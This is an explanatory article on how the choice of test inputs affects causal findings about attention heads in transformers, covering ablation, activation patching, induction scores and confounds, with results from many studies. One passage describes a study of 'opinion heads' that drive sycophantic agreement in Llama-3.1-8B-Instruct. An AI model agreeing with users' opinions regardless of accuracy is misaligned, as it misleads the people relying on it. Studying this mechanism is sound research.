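# How the Choice of Test Inputs Affects Causal Findings about Attention Heads

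## What a causal test of an attention head measures

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Without them, the prediction at each position could use only the token at that position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of the research on heads, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10.

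Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, including what each attention head does. They usually test a head by disabling it or replacing its output, running the model on some text, and recording how the predictions change. The text may be random tokens shown twice, a fixed sentence with different names inserted, or passages sampled from a corpus. The size of the recorded change depends on this choice, so the same head can appear indispensable on one kind of text and nearly unused on another.

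### How a head reads and writes

Most later work relies on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token at that position. Each layer adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the starting code and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

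A head computes its addition to the stream in three steps. It multiplies the vector x<sub>j</sub> at each position j by a matrix W<sub>V</sub> to get a value vector v<sub>j</sub>. It then forms a weighted sum of the value vectors for the current position i, r<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, where the weight A<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly position i attends to position j. Finally, it multiplies r<sub>i</sub> by a second matrix, W<sub>O</sub>, and adds the result to the stream at position i. The weights come from a separate calculation that compares the vector at i with the vector at each j, so where a head attends is determined separately from what it moves from there. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one head's output without changing the others in that layer, although later layers will respond to the altered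 sum.

Only an intervention can show whether a model's output depends on an attention head. Early work tended to infer a head's function from plots of its attention weights, which are easy to make. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how this practice lost credibility. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little.

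### The induction head

Induction is the best-known function that researchers have assigned to a head. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" later appears again. An induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Dursley", the token after the first "Mrs", and raises its logit, which makes the model more likely to predict it next. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" therefore contains the information that "Mrs" came just before, and the induction head matches the current token against that information.

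*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The earlier occurrence is the head's trigger, the property of the input that sets off the behaviour under test.

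The trigger can also lead to worse predictions in real text. Olsson and colleagues used the opening of *Harry Potter* to compare models before and after the short phase of training in which induction heads form. The later models were better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name was repeated, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". The comparison ties this change to the period when the heads appear, not to any single head. Still, it fits the mechanism, and it means that a head's contribution can be positive at some positions and negative at others within one paragraph.

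### Removing or replacing a head's output

Ablation removes a head's contribution by overwriting its output with another value, called the replacement activation. This value may be zero, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input.

Even the simplest test, zeroing a head's output, is easy to implement incorrectly. GPT-2's code places the outputs of a layer's twelve heads side by side and multiplies them all by one large matrix, so each number in the result can include contributions from every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication and compared it with a correct version that zeroes the slice before it. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five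 most important heads shared no heads.

Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If this makes "Paris" likely again, the component matters for producing that answer.

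One can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether the behaviour needs that component. If the model needs two heads to produce an answer, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it.

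Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt affects which components it finds. If a researcher pairs "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds components that handle the landmark. If the second prompt is instead an Italian translation of the first, the experiment finds components that handle the language and largely misses the recall of the fact.

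### Scoring the change

Three measures are common. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top-ranked token is correct. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and a loss of one nat means the probability has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, for instance "Mary" minus "John".

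Accuracy is the crudest measure, and how crude it is depends on the inputs. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got none of 200 small additions right and 99.5% of 200 copying prompts. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, the model may lose a lot of confidence without changing its top-ranked token. Log-probability changes in both situations, but it cannot separate a head that promotes names in general from one that promotes the correct name. Logit difference can, but it sometimes rises when the intervention has only lowered the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most but still advise computing several measures, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

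The same measures apply to groups of heads. A circuit is a set of components and connections that a researcher proposes as the part of the model responsible for some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a circuit of 26 heads for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should finish with "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, and the intact model's mean logit difference was 3.56 across 100,000 of them. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it and measured again. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit reproduced about 87% of the behaviour, a share called its faithfulness.

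*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines this circuit and two others, and reports that small, reasonable-seeming changes to the measurement method often shift the score significantly.

### The effect is an average over inputs

All of these experiments compute some form of the same quantity. Let m(x) be the chosen measure on input x, and let m(x; h ← a) be the same measure after the researcher has replaced the output of head h with the activation a. The effect of the head over a distribution of inputs D is

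$$\text{effect}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, m(x) - m(x;\, h \leftarrow a) \,\big]$$

A positive value means that the model does worse without the head. Inputs appear directly in the formula as D. They also enter through h and a, but papers are often much less explicit about those.

Researchers usually choose the head h because it scored well on some measure. With 144 candidates, some will score well by luck, and measuring them again on the same examples would count that luck as part of the effect. Huang therefore chose the top five heads on 100 copying prompts and measured them on another 100, where their mean effect was 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for five heads drawn at random. This is good practice, but it only guards against lucky selection. Both sets of prompts came from the same generator, which lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so a head that works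 only on that format would still score well on both.

Other studies choose heads on one kind of input and measure them on another. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ranks the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score, ablates the top 1% and 3%, and measures how much performance drops on language tasks and abstract pattern tasks. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes its induction score on 1,000 common tokens shown twice and ablates the highest-scoring heads. A finding on the second kind of input is more persuasive because nobody picked the heads for doing well on it. But the ranking may have missed heads that do a related job only in prose.

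The replacement activation a also depends on a choice of inputs when it is an average or comes from another run. Wang and colleagues averaged over a second set of sentences, which had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names instead of two names with one repeated. This average preserves information about the grammar but removes the information that a name was repeated. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the replacement would still have contained information about the repetition, and a head that signals it could have seemed to have little effect.

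### How often the trigger occurs

A head's average effect depends on how often its trigger occurs in D. Suppose a head has an effect of 2 nats at positions where its trigger occurs and no effect elsewhere. If the trigger occurs at a fraction p of the positions in D, the average effect is 2p nats. In a text made of a passage repeated once word for word, the trigger occurs at about half the positions, so the average effect is about 1 nat. In ordinary text where the trigger occurs at 2% of positions, the average effect is 0.04 nats.

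The head does the same thing in both texts, and both numbers are correct. The 1.0 measured on repeated text is more informative about whether the head can copy and how strongly, but a researcher deciding whether the model could do without the head on everyday text needs the 0.04 measured on a corpus. Researchers go wrong when they call the head important to the model in general because of the 1.0, or dismiss it because of the 0.04. The 0.04 is also ambiguous, because a head worth 0.04 nats at every position would produce the same figure.

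Two percent is a realistic order of magnitude. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports that 1.7% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, complete a rare two-token sequence that has already appeared in the same context. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) reports 6.4% for the Pile, a mixed corpus. Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute part of the gap to the choice of corpus and to the way each study splits text into tokens. For the invented head, the two shares would give average effects of about 0.03 and 0.13 nats, a fourfold difference between two samples of ordinary text. Both counts leave out common pairs such as "of the", which a model may know from training, so a head that responds to any repetition would act more often than these shares suggest.

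A head that is rarely triggered can still be important. In Arora and colleagues' comparison of attention with rival designs that lack it, the 6.4% of tokens accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a smaller effect from removing the information about position that a cluster of heads writes. Loss rose by an average of 0.0117 nats per token, which is easy to overlook. The increase was 0.028 on tokens inside numbers and 0.002 on punctuation, while loss fell slightly on the later pieces of split words.

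### False claims and overextended ones

A claim about a head can be false or overextended, and the two errors call for different corrections. A claim is false if the head does not do what is claimed even on the inputs of the original test. The program that Huang audited would have led to false claims, because its intervention never isolated the heads named in the results. A claim is overextended if the head does what is claimed on the tested inputs, but the claim also covers inputs on which the head does not do it. Activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda put it, "does not make statements for model behaviour outside these specific distributions", and the same holds for ablation.

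The effect of Huang's five heads on copying held up on new prompts, but removing the heads also hurt addition. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on addition by 0.139 nats, a margin that about 8% of randomly drawn sets of five heads equalled or beat. In a larger rerun, the margin fell to 0.056 nats and the share rose to about 27%. The evidence supports the claim that these heads matter for copying prompts of this form, but not the stronger claim that they are copying heads.

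For the invented head, measuring the effect separately at positions with and without the trigger, in each kind of text, would distinguish the two failures. If the effect is still 2 nats at trigger positions in ordinary prose, the claim that the head copies still holds, and the average is low only because prose seldom repeats itself. If the effect there drops to zero but remains 2 nats on repeated text, the head copies under some narrower condition that repeated text happens to meet, and the claim must be narrowed to match.

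## Stating the claim and choosing the test inputs

A researcher can reconcile the claim "this head copies repeated tokens" with almost any result. If removing the head has little effect on a novel, the researcher can say that novels may repeat tokens too rarely. If removing it also worsens predictions on text without repetition, the researcher can say that the head may have a second function. The claim becomes testable once the researcher specifies what triggers the head, which texts the claim covers and what effect removing the head should have when the trigger is absent.

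A claim about a hypothetical head might have two parts. In English prose and word lists of up to 200 tokens, removing the head lowers the log-probability of the next token by at least 1 nat whenever that token also followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When the current token has not appeared before, removing the head changes the log-probability by less than 0.05 nats. An experiment can contradict either part, and a failure in prose would count against the claim because the claim covers prose.

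The trigger needs particular care because "repeated" has more than one meaning. It can mean that a word occurred earlier, or that it occurred earlier right after the same preceding word. A head that detects duplicates needs only the earlier occurrence, while an induction head can predict the next word only if the order recurs too. A passage repeated word for word meets both conditions, so testing on one cannot distinguish the two heads.

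A head's effect without the trigger depends on the comparison text. Huang used simple additions, which contain nothing to copy. But additions also differ from his copying prompts in vocabulary, format and difficulty, and any of these could change a head's effect. Lists in the same format, with three new words after the full stop, would have been a closer comparison.

Huang also ranks causal claims by strength. He places a measured effect of an intervention below a contribution specific to one task, and that below an account of what the head computes. The positions of his five heads suggest why the distinction matters. Four of them (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10 and L1H3) are in the first two layers. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) ran the repeated-random-token test on the same model and classed 16 heads as induction heads, all in layers 5 to 11. At most one of Huang's five, L11H0, can be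 among them, so the other four are not the heads that find and copy the answer.

### The main families of test input

Most test inputs belong to one of six families, which differ in what they hold constant.

| Input family | What it controls | What is unnatural about it | Wrong conclusion to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | Removes grammar and meaning, so only copying from the first block can predict the second | A meaningless block recurs word for word, at a constant distance | The head matters as much in prose, or a head that fails here never copies |
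| Synthetic word lists | The words, their order, the length of the list and the gap before it recurs | Bare words with almost no grammar between them | The head tracks repetition in general, when it tracks this list format |
| Templates | The grammar and the position of every slot | The same frame in every input, with the key words always in the same places | The head tracks a meaning or a grammatical role, when it tracks a position |
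| Symbolic prompts | The number and order of the symbols, with all other text fixed | The symbols have no ordinary meaning, and there may be no correct answer | The head weighs evidence of any kind, when it responds to these symbols |
| Corpus passages containing the trigger | The presence of the trigger, in wording that people wrote | The trigger is far more common than in the whole corpus, and the selected passages may share a topic or style | The trigger caused an effect that came from the kind of passage selected |
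| Unselected corpus text | Only the choice of corpus | Little, though every corpus is a narrow sample of language | The head does almost nothing, because its average effect is small |

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which respond when a prompt includes someone's opinion about the answer. It uses the random-token test to check whether these are just induction heads copying the answer from the opinion. On 50 random tokens shown twice, only seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both criteria for an induction head, and none of the seven was an opinion head. This leaves open whether opinion heads copy only in meaningful text, so a second test used prompts that described the favoured answer without any of its tokens. The same heads still carried the opinion, which copying a token cannot explain.

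Symbolic prompts give finer control over quantities. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied the counts and order of two symbols in an otherwise fixed prompt and measured how strongly Pythia-410M favored one answer token over another. Ablating between 1 and 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect of the counts. They selected the heads separately for four kinds of ordering, so these figures do not describe a single set of counting heads. They then tested the heads on natural-language reports.

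With corpus passages, a researcher can limit scoring to the positions where the trigger occurs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this for four heads in OLMoE, an open language model, that it had found using synthetic input. At positions in web text where induction could supply the next token, ablating these heads lowered the target's logit 13.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. This method does not measure the effect of ablation at other positions.

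Unselected text can reveal functions that nobody thought to write a prompt for. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* ranks heads by how far their output departs from their average behaviour over a corpus. Heads that earlier studies had linked to learning from context clustered near the top, along with heads that track position or content.

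### Properties that vary along with the trigger

Adding a repetition to a text almost always changes something else. To find out what, a researcher can put an input with the trigger next to one without it and compare them property by property. With 50 random tokens shown twice, the comparison turns up several differences between the second block and the first:

- Position: every token that the model can copy is in the second half, so a head that matters more at later positions seems to respond to repetition. The distance is constant too. The token to copy is always 49 positions back, and a head that attends 49 positions back regardless of content would pass the attention part of the test. In Huang's lists, the answer is always four positions back.
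- Length: the model has more context in the second block. A head's attention weights sum to one, so in a longer text they may spread over more tokens.
- Number of distinct tokens: the full input has 100 tokens but only 50 different ones. A control of the same length without repetition has 100 different ones.
- Predictability: the second block is nearly certain and the first is nearly impossible to guess. A head that acts whenever the model is confident would seem to act on repetition. Prose often has repetition without certainty. As *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, "the" and "New" can have many different successors within one text.

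Token frequency causes less trouble here, because both blocks contain the same tokens. In prose, the words that recur most are common ones such as "the" and "of", so comparing repeated words with new ones partly compares common words with rare ones. Even random-token tests may exclude very common and very rare tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), for example, leaves out the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary.

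### Building matched inputs

Matched inputs differ in the trigger and in as little else as possible. No single pair can hold everything else constant. The length of a text is the number of distinct tokens plus the number of repetitions, so changing one of these at a fixed length changes the other. Researchers therefore need several comparisons, each separating the trigger from a different property.

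The noun lists in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) are a good example to follow. In a short story, Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The second list is identical to the first, has the same nouns in a new order, or has new nouns. Armeni and colleagues measured surprisal (negative log-probability) on both lists. For ten arbitrary nouns, GPT-2's surprisal on the second list was 2% of its surprisal on the first when the lists were identical, 58% when the nouns were reordered and 96% when they were new.

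The new list matches the repeated one in length and position, so based on the 96% result, these two properties account for very little of the drop. The reordered list contains the same words in a different order, so the fall from 96% to 58% reflects information about which words are in the list, and the further fall to 2% reflects information about their order. Even with complete information about the words, the model would have some surprisal on the reordered list, because when k words remain it can only give each a probability of 1/k.

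Armeni and colleagues dealt with the remaining properties one at a time. They rotated each list so that every noun appeared in every position, varied the list from 3 to 10 nouns with the gap held constant, and varied the gap from 26 to 435 tokens with the list held at 10 nouns. GPT-2's recall of identical lists barely changed. They did not test individual heads, but they scrambled the matrices that determine attention in every layer. For lists of related nouns, recall then got worse, with the score on identical lists rising from 3% to 90%. This matched the score on reordered lists, so the damaged model no longer used the order of the nouns. They could not have found this by testing identical lists alone.

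Matching words takes more work because they differ in many ways. To test how heads respond to similar words, Balogh chose 100 target words from high, middle and low frequency bands and put them in sentences such as "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed". He replaced the second "chapter" with words at graded distances from it in the model's token embeddings, from "sections" to "sulfur", and with "marble", an unrelated word of similar frequency. If a head responds to "chapter" but not to "marble", frequency cannot be the reason.

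Activation patching also needs matched inputs. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose removal worsened performance by 1.875 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. To test whether the leading head, L0H0, carries the operation, Quirke copied its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but copying the activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338. Without this same-operation control, the tests could not have shown that the patch transferred something general about the prompts rather than addition.

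### The "Bloom filter" heads

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that is not, and these false positives become more common as the set grows. Balogh proposed that some heads in GPT-2 small check in a similar way whether the current token has already occurred.

He began with 100 matched triplets of sentences. In the exact-repeat version, a content word appears twice, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The no-repeat version has the same structure but repeats no content word, and the synonym version replaces the second "doctor" with "physician". Four heads attended from a repeated word to its first occurrence between 51 and 146 times as strongly as from a new word to a random earlier position. For the next-ranked head, the ratio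 was 2.7. Attention for synonyms was 29% as strong as for exact repeats in L1H11 and 25% in L3H0, but only 8% in L0H1 and 1% in L0H5.

These results support a claim about repetition. The comparison with a Bloom filter also requires false positives to rise with the number of distinct tokens n, along the curve

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

where m is the filter's size in bits and k is the number of codes it computes for each item. Balogh counted a false positive when a new token gave the earlier text an attention weight above 0.1. L3H0 fitted the curve with an R² of 0.99, meaning that the curve accounted for 99% of the variation, at m = 59 and k = 2.16. With these values, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 2% at 5 distinct tokens and 69% at 50.

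The first experiment added distinct tokens by making the text longer, so text length rose with the number of distinct tokens. Balogh repeated it with every input fixed at 200 tokens, using padding to fill the positions left over after the distinct tokens and five new test tokens. L3H0 now gave 100% false positives at every load, from 5 to 180 distinct tokens, as did three ordinary heads that he used as controls. He concluded that L3H0 attends to all earlier text, reclassified it as a "prefix-attention head" and called the original curve an artefact of sequence length.

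The control refutes the capacity claim, since a filter that gives the same reading at 5 and 180 items is not filling up. The explanation by length is less secure, because L3H0 stayed at 100% in a further control where Balogh held the number of distinct tokens at 50 and varied the length from 55 to 200. Length alone therefore did not reproduce the rising curve either, and something else probably changed between the two procedures.

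Three heads passed the control. L0H1 never exceeded 4.0% false positives and L0H5 never exceeded 0.7%, so both detect repetition accurately. They fit the Bloom filter curve poorly, however, because a filter with 64 bits (the width of a GPT-2 head) would be almost full at 180 items. Only L1H11 followed the curve, with a false positive rate that rose from 62.7% at 5 distinct tokens to 97.3% at 20 and 100% from 50 onwards. Balogh reports an R² of 1.0 for this head, but the fit uses two free parameters on five points, four of them at or near the maximum. The evidence that any head in GPT-2 small behaves like a Bloom filter is therefore much weaker than the evidence that three heads detect repeated tokens.

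Balogh also tested the four original candidates on 761 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 35,998 pairs of repeated tokens. The three survivors attended to repeated tokens 22.6 to 53.8 times as strongly as to others, while control heads averaged 0.6. Their response to repetition therefore extends beyond the sentence frames. But L3H0 also passed, scoring 15.4 against Balogh's threshold of 3. The test measured only the preference for repeated tokens, not the disputed capacity curve, so it could not have exposed the error. The result also fits poorly with L3H0's new label, because a head that attended equally to all earlier text would score about 1. L3H0 seems to prefer earlier occurrences of a token but to lack the limited capacity that Balogh first attributed to it.

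### Why the same confound would mislead an ablation

The error about L3H0 arose in measurements of attention, before any intervention, but an ablation on the same inputs would have led to the same error. Suppose that removing a head does more damage in longer texts, whatever they contain. If every longer text also has more distinct tokens, the damage rises with the number of distinct tokens too, and the results look like evidence of a filter filling up. Ablation shows that the model depended on the head for those inputs, but not which property of the inputs made the head matter.

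Testing on sentences without the trigger guards against part of this problem. Balogh replaced the outputs of his four candidate heads with their averages and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Results from the repeat sentences alone would have suggested that the heads help handle repetition, but the heads mattered at least as much when no word was repeated. Zeroing the outputs instead caused damage only on the repeat sentences, so the finding also depends on the replacement activation.

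Rivière and Trott (2025) found a positional confound in a study that did include ablations, *Start Making Sense(s)*. They looked for heads in Pythia-14M that help to settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". From the noun, L2H1 (head (3,2) in their numbering, which starts from one) directed an average of 76% of its attention to the adjective. The head might simply attend to whatever token comes just before, so they subtracted its average attention to preceding tokens in general, and a preference for the adjective remained.

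In all of these sentences, however, the adjective came directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott wrote "friendly sort of lamb" instead, L2H1 attended mainly to "of". A neighbouring head, L2H0, still attended to "friendly", but neither head responded consistently when a verb or another noun indicated the noun's meaning.

The ablations used only the original sentences. Rivière and Trott measured how well the distance between the model's representations of a noun in two sentences predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings were. Disabling the attention of L2H0 and L2H1, separately and together, hurt these predictions more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did, and L2H1 mattered more late in training. The damage from disabling L2H1 would be expected if it were a disambiguation head, but also if it passed on the preceding word regardless of what that word was,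 because the preceding word is always the clue in these sentences. Repeating the ablation with "sort of" inserted could distinguish these explanations, but Rivière and Trott had no human ratings for those sentences.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an influential early warning about choosing a single source of text. They fed 624,712 sentences from four datasets to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They then read the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for a common theme.

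In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear but different function for the unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the units they examined.

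They ran the same procedure on random directions, which mix all 768 units in arbitrary proportions. Annotators agreed that 82% of these sets of sentences had a pattern, compared with 80% for single units and 14% for sentences drawn at random. A convincing theme was therefore no evidence that a unit had its own function. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes partly to annotators seeing patterns too readily, and partly to the arrangement of BERT's sentence vectors. Similar sentences have vectors that lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic changes with the dataset.

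Some associations held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

The study read activations without altering them and did not examine attention heads, but a causal test can begin with the same mistake. A researcher who infers a head's trigger from its strongest examples in one corpus may build every later prompt around a pattern peculiar to that corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which traces how attention heads activate neurons that predict particular tokens, addresses this risk by drawing each set of prompts from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper notes that a neuron could still mislead researchers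 if its strongest activations all come from one kind of text. Using two sources also gives only limited protection, since many of the associations that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in two datasets disappeared when they added a third.

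## Tests on repeated text

Researchers usually identify induction heads by running a model on a block of random tokens shown twice. Later studies use these labels to study ordinary text, so any error in the labels carries over.

### Running the test

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ran a typical version on six models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters:

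1. Draw 128 tokens at random, giving every token in the vocabulary the same chance.
2. Build a prompt from a start-of-text marker, the block of 128 tokens and an exact copy of the block.
3. Run the model on 32 such prompts, each with a new block. Record every head's attention weights and the loss at every position (the negative log-probability of the token that comes next).
4. Rank the heads by how strongly they attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, ablate the highest-ranked heads and measure the loss again.

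The ranking uses the induction score. Suppose a block of N tokens fills positions 1 to N and its copy fills positions N+1 to 2N. In the version that *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses, the score of a head is

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where k counts through the block and A<sub>ij</sub> is again the weight that position i gives to position j. If the block is "lamp seven under blue", N is 4 and the second "seven" is at position 6. The score counts the attention that position 6 gives to position 3, which holds "under", the token after the first "seven". The sum leaves out the last token of the copy, because the block ends there. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. With a block of 128 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.005.

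A second measure, which Wang calls the induction gain, is the average loss in the first block minus the average loss in the second. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats in the first block and 0.21 in the second, a gain of 12.40. Unlike the induction score, which describes one head's attention, the gain describes how well the whole model copies. To connect the two, a researcher has to ablate heads and measure how much the gain falls.

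### Why the tokens are random

A model that correctly finishes a repeated English sentence may have copied it, or may have predicted the ending from what it learned in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) encountered this ambiguity in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* when testing models on WikiText passages. Early in training, one of their models became more accurate at finishing passages shown twice, but it was equally accurate when the passages appeared only once, so the improvement came from getting better at predicting English.

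Testing on random tokens rules out this explanation. No token in the first block gives any information about the next, so the model can predict the second block only by using the first. A head also cannot score well by having learned particular pairs, because the tokens change with every prompt. Olsson and colleagues point out that an induction head's rule applies to any two tokens, unlike a memorised table of common sequences.

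Olsson and colleagues also defined induction heads by this test for a practical reason. In earlier work on very small models, they had recognised these heads from their weight matrices, but doing so is much more complicated in large models with other kinds of layer. The repeated-block test works the same way on a model of any size and needs no labelled data.

### The cost of unfamiliar text

Random tokens are very unlike the text that models learn from. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. GPT-2 small's loss in the first block is higher, at 12.61 nats, because the model gives most of its probability to tokens that are likely in ordinary text and very little to most random tokens.

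A model can have a large gain and still copy poorly. In Wang's results, Pythia-160m has a loss of 24.55 nats in the first block and 7.33 in the second. Its gain of 17.2 nats is larger than GPT-2 small's because its first-block loss is so high. In the second block, its loss corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.07% for the correct token, compared with 81% for GPT-2 small. Studies that report the gain should therefore report both losses, as Wang does.

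### High attention scores and small effects

An induction head is defined as a head that attends to the right token and raises that token's logit. The induction score measures only the attention. It also does not show that the model needs the head to copy, which is a stronger claim.

Wang tested the last point by fixing the outputs of each model's five highest-scoring heads at their averages. Wang also used the models' weights to find groups of heads that are unusually well placed to read one another's output, then ablated the group that contained most of the five. The percentages below show how much of the induction gain disappeared. A figure above 100% means the second block became harder to predict than the first.

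| Model | Heads in the group | Five highest-scoring heads | Group without those five | Whole group | Same number of random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
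| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

In GPT-2 small, the five heads account for 60.8% of the gain, while five random heads from the same layers typically account for 0.5%. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, heads chosen by the same rule account for less than 5%. GPT-Neo-125M has the highest figure, but Wang treats that model as a caveat because removing 32 random heads eliminated 63.5% of its gain.

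The heads in the larger models could still be copying even though removing them has small effects, since many heads can copy at once and the remaining ones may compensate. There is some evidence of this in GPT-2-medium. Removing its five highest-scoring heads from the intact model reduces the gain by 4.7%, but removing them after the rest of the group reduces it by a further 18 percentage points. The GPT-2-large result is harder to interpret because ablating the rest of its group also raises the loss in the first block, where there is nothing to copy, from 12.56 to 14.84 nats. Some of the damage must therefore not be specific to copying.

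Removing heads one at a time would show even less. In GPT-2 small, L4H11 copies information about the preceding token, which induction heads need, and its weights connect it to all five induction heads more strongly than any other head's do. Removing it reduces the gain by only 1.9%, and removing the other 24 members of the group reduces it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%.

### Where to draw the line

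The score is continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends partly on the chosen threshold. Wang takes the top five in GPT-2 small, while Balogh counts 16 in the same model. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 score between 0.90 and 0.93. L9H9 and L9H6, which an earlier study had identified as copying names in fixed sentences, score 0.45 and 0.44. These two would count as induction heads at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5.

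Scores can be less clear-cut in larger models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* reports an average score of 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. With scores this close together, choosing the top 100 separates heads that barely differ. The study of opinion heads described earlier found only seven induction heads in the same model, but it used a much shorter block and also required the heads to raise the right logit. The results are compatible, but the two studies would label very different sets of heads as induction heads.

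### When nearly every token has a match

An induction head could predict every token of the second block except its first. Evidence that the text is repeating also builds up, since by the tenth token the previous nine have all matched the first block in order. Huang's copying lists provide the same kind of evidence on a smaller scale, with three matching words before the answer. Matches in ordinary text are often much shorter.

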